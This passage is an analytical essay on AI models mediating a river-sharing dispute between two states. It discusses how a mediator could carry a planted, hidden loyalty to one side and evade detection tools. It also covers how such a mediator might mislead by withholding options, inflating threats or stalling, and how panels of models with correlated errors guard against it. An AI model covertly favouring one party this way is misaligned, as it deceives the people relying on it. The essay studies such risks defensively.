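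Suppose a tool were as accurate as Bulut's, flagging 85% of loyal models and about 2% of honest ones, and B initially saw a 5% chance that the mediator was loyal to A. A flag would raise this to about 67%, and a clean reading would lower it to about 0.8%. But if A had designed the loyalty to evade the tool, the detection rate might be only 10%, and a clean reading would lower B's estimate only to 4.6%. Practice models can measure a tool's false alarm rate fairly well, but its detection rate depends on how well A hid the loyalty.

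The treaty should therefore specify in advance that an unconfirmed alarm entitles the worried state to a fixed number of additional tests of its own choosing, at shared cost and with a deadline. If any alarm could disqualify the mediator, a state could block it by building an unreliable tool, while auditors who ignored unconfirmed alarms might discard the only warning of a real loyalty. After the additional tests, the auditors would publish the tool's original reading, its error rates on the practice models and the test results.

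## Using several mediators when doubt remains

B may finish every inspection and still see a small chance that the mediator is secretly loyal to A. The two states can then involve other models in the mediation to limit the harm one compromised model could do.

| Arrangement | What one corrupt model can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The shared mediator drafts proposals, and each state's own model must endorse them | Block proposals, or draft tilted ones and hope they pass | Two partisan models may block nearly everything |
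| Each state picks a model, they jointly pick a third, and the majority decides | Little, unless it is the third | The third model usually decides |
| Several independently built models must all agree | Block proposals | The models may share a fault |

Suppose the shared mediator drafts 100 proposals, of which 80 are fair and 20 are tilted towards A. A's model approves all of these 20, so only B's model can block them. Either model may also block a fair proposal by mistake. Suppose for now that the two models' mistakes are unrelated.

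| | Fair proposals that pass | Tilted proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| No veto | 80 | 20 |
| Each model blocks 10% of fair proposals; B's misses 10% of tilted ones | 65 | 2 |
| Each model blocks 40% of fair proposals; B's misses 2% of tilted ones | 29 | fewer than 1 |

The moderate veto blocks 18 tilted proposals and 15 fair ones. Making both models stricter blocks another 36 fair proposals but fewer than two additional tilted ones. If A and B are close to a conflict, losing a fair settlement could be worse than accepting a tilted one.

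With three models, A and B can take the middle figure. If A's model proposes 60 units for A, B's proposes 35 and the third proposes 48, the result is 48, and A gains nothing by training its model to propose 90. Real settlements have many terms and no obvious middle, so the models would have to vote on complete packages. The third model would then decide whenever the other two disagreed, like the chair of the auditors, so it needs as much checking as a single mediator. The states' own models need much less checking for bias, because everybody knows which side each is likely to favour.

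### Arbitrators appointed by the parties

International arbitration has long used a similar arrangement. Each party usually appoints one member of a three-person tribunal, and the third is chosen through a procedure meant to ensure neutrality. All three are supposed to be impartial. *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality* (Rogers, 2023) cites a survey in which 79% of respondents said that party appointments gave parties greater confidence in the process. Critics reply that the practice introduces bias into the tribunal.

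Past cases can't easily settle the argument, because parties choose arbitrators who already seem sympathetic (the selection effect), and being appointed by a party might also change how an arbitrator judges (the affiliation effect). In *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (2017), the legal scholar Sergio Puig and the political scientist Anton Strezhnev separated the two with an experiment designed to estimate the causal effect of the appointing party.

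The researchers surveyed arbitration professionals in 2015 about an imaginary dispute between a foreign investor and a state. A companion paper, *The David Effect and ISDS* (2017), describes the design. Participants read that they were on a tribunal that had already decided who won, and that each party wanted the other to pay its legal costs. They were randomly assigned to read that the investor, the state or both together had appointed them, or to read nothing about who had. The researchers then asked who should pay. They chose legal costs because the rules give arbitrators a lot of discretion and there is little precedent.

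Participants were randomly told which party had "appointed" them, so selection could not explain any difference. According to Puig's summary in Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, participants appointed by one party were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other party pay. The researchers sent 28,832 e-mails, many to dead addresses, and the estimate comes from 266 participants. Only about 16% of those surveyed had arbitrated a dispute between an investor and a state. The experiment also could not show how one member's bias affects a whole tribunal's decision.

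Two opposite biases may partly cancel out on a tribunal, but a bias that all three members share will not. The same survey found a shared bias, with participants about 14 percentage points more likely to make the loser pay some or all of the winner's costs when the winner came from a poorer country.

Evidence from real awards is more favourable to party-appointed arbitrators. In the two main studies of dissent, 78% to 84% of awards were unanimous, which would be unlikely if arbitrators simply voted for their side. Rogers also objects that these studies counted every separate opinion as a dissent, including some that agreed with the result. However, one study she discusses found that nearly all dissenting opinions by party-appointed arbitrators favoured the party that had appointed them. She defends these arbitrators as a check on groupthink and a counterweight to each other. But some may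 join the majority to protect their careers, since she also cites a study in which arbitrators who dissented were later appointed as chair less often.

For AI models, the affiliation effect should be fairly easy to reduce. Puig suggests not telling arbitrators who appointed them, although a reader of his summary doubted this would work, because an arbitrator could probably guess once the arguments began. A and B can omit who appointed a model from its instructions and start the model afresh for each session. The selection effect is likely to be much worse. A party can only search for a sympathetic human arbitrator, but a state can train a sympathetic model, and that model has no professional reputation to protect.

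### Whether different models make different mistakes

If three models each miss 10% of tilted proposals, and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same proposal only once in 1,000 times. Measurements of real models suggest that shared misses are far more common than that.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one large set of multiple-choice results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

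*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even across developers. When models were used as judges, each gave higher marks to models that resembled it, after controlling for accuracy. B's model might therefore endorse the mediator's proposals partly because the two models are similar.

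The closest test of a panel is by Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models always err together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes. For $k$ models with average correlation $\rho$, it is

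$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

The nine models together were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72% of the time, practically the same as its best member alone. If the models had erred independently, it would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the panel's worth to 1.9 independent votes, so picking models from different companies is not enough to make their errors independent.

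Other measurements also show that different models tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. On legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

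However, the correlation varies a lot with the task. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's errors were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, although most of the other models' errors were closely related. In Kohli's test, Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair, at 0.60. A and B therefore can't look up which models are independent and will have to measure the correlation on invented river disputes.

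#### Why the mistakes are shared

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a claim that is common online can mislead all of the models. Many models also share a base model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. If A and B each fine-tuned a copy of the same base model, their models would probably share most of its biases.

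Developers also train models on text that other models have written or graded. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites evidence that repeated training on such text makes a model's language less varied. Such text can also pass on hidden preferences through subliminal learning.

Running one mediator three times is no substitute for using several different mediators. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports a median correlation of 1.00 between repeated runs of the same model, and a majority vote of three runs hardly reduced errors.

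#### A panel of three

A simple model shows what correlation does to three mediators. Suppose each misses a tilted proposal with probability $q$ = 10%. With probability $\rho$ they all behave identically, and otherwise they err independently. The correlation between any two is then exactly $\rho$, and the chance that all three miss the tilt is

$$\rho q + (1-\rho)q^3.$$

| Correlation | Equivalent independent votes | A majority misses the tilt | All three miss the tilt |
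|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.12 | 2.4 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 10% | 10% |

At Kohli's correlation of 0.39, all three models miss the tilt together 40 times as often as independent models would. The panel still does better than one model, but a unanimous endorsement is much weaker evidence than A and B might think.

Real errors may cluster differently. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on 3.3% of one set of questions, about 30 times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from their average correlation. A and B should therefore count joint failures directly. Their auditors could hide tilts in several hundred practice proposals and record how often every model on the panel misses the same one.

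If the models often fail together, adding more of the same kind won't help much. At a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Adding a few human water experts could help more, since Kohli estimates that human panels have roughly twice as many effective votes as AI panels.

These measurements cover ordinary mistakes, not deliberate sabotage. A loyalty that A planted in one model during fine-tuning should not appear in a model from an unrelated developer. The other models on the panel may still fail to detect the resulting tilt, but they lack the loyalty that would lead them to support it. A panel built on different base models therefore protects B better against a loyalty planted in one model than against a leaning that most models share.

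### What the right to refuse protects

B is also protected because it can reject any settlement. Suppose again that A needs at least 40 of the river's 100 units and B at least 45, this time because that is what each would get without a deal. If the agreed standard splits the remaining 15 equally, B should get 52.5. A mediator loyal to A could propose 46 for B, which B might accept because it is more than 45. But B will not knowingly accept less than 45, so it can lose at most 7.5 units to favouritism over the division.

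The limit holds only if B knows what it would get without a deal. A rigged mediator could exaggerate A's readiness to fight, so that B would expect less without a deal and accept 43. B should make its own estimate of that outcome and not rely on the mediator's.

A mediator can also favour A while making only proposals that look fair. Suppose the signed standard allows A between 40 and 55 units, and five workable packages would give A 42, 45, 48, 51 and 54. The mediator shows the states only the last two. B argues hard for 51, gets it and believes it has won, although a package with three more units for B was available. Models that only vote on proposals would not catch this, because both proposals comply with the standard. At least one other model should draft its own list of packages from the same facts, so that both states can see what the mediator left out.

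Delay can help one side too. Suppose A is building a second reservoir that will reduce the water B gets if there is no deal from 45 units to 35. A mediator loyal to A could ask for more data and reopen settled clauses until the reservoir is finished. B would then have to consider offers that it could have refused a year earlier. A and B can guard against this by setting a deadline for the talks and agreeing that neither will build anything on the river before then.

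Refusing is also politically damaging. If three models have endorsed a proposal, the government that rejects it will look unreasonable, even if all three made the same mistake. A and B could keep the endorsements confidential until both have answered.

With an arbitrator, B would lose this protection altogether. Rogers notes that courts do not review the substance of international arbitral awards. An arbitrator loyal to A could give B 30 units, 22.5 fewer than the standard requires. That shortfall is three times the most B could lose through the mediator's division of the water. If B would tolerate a 10% chance that the mediator was rigged, then to keep its expected loss the same, it should tolerate only about a 3% chance that the arbitrator was. That would require much stronger evidence about the model's loyalties.

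A and B could reduce the difference by agreeing beforehand that no award may give B less than 45 units or A less than 40. Each would then have to reveal its limit, or a figure close to it, to the other.
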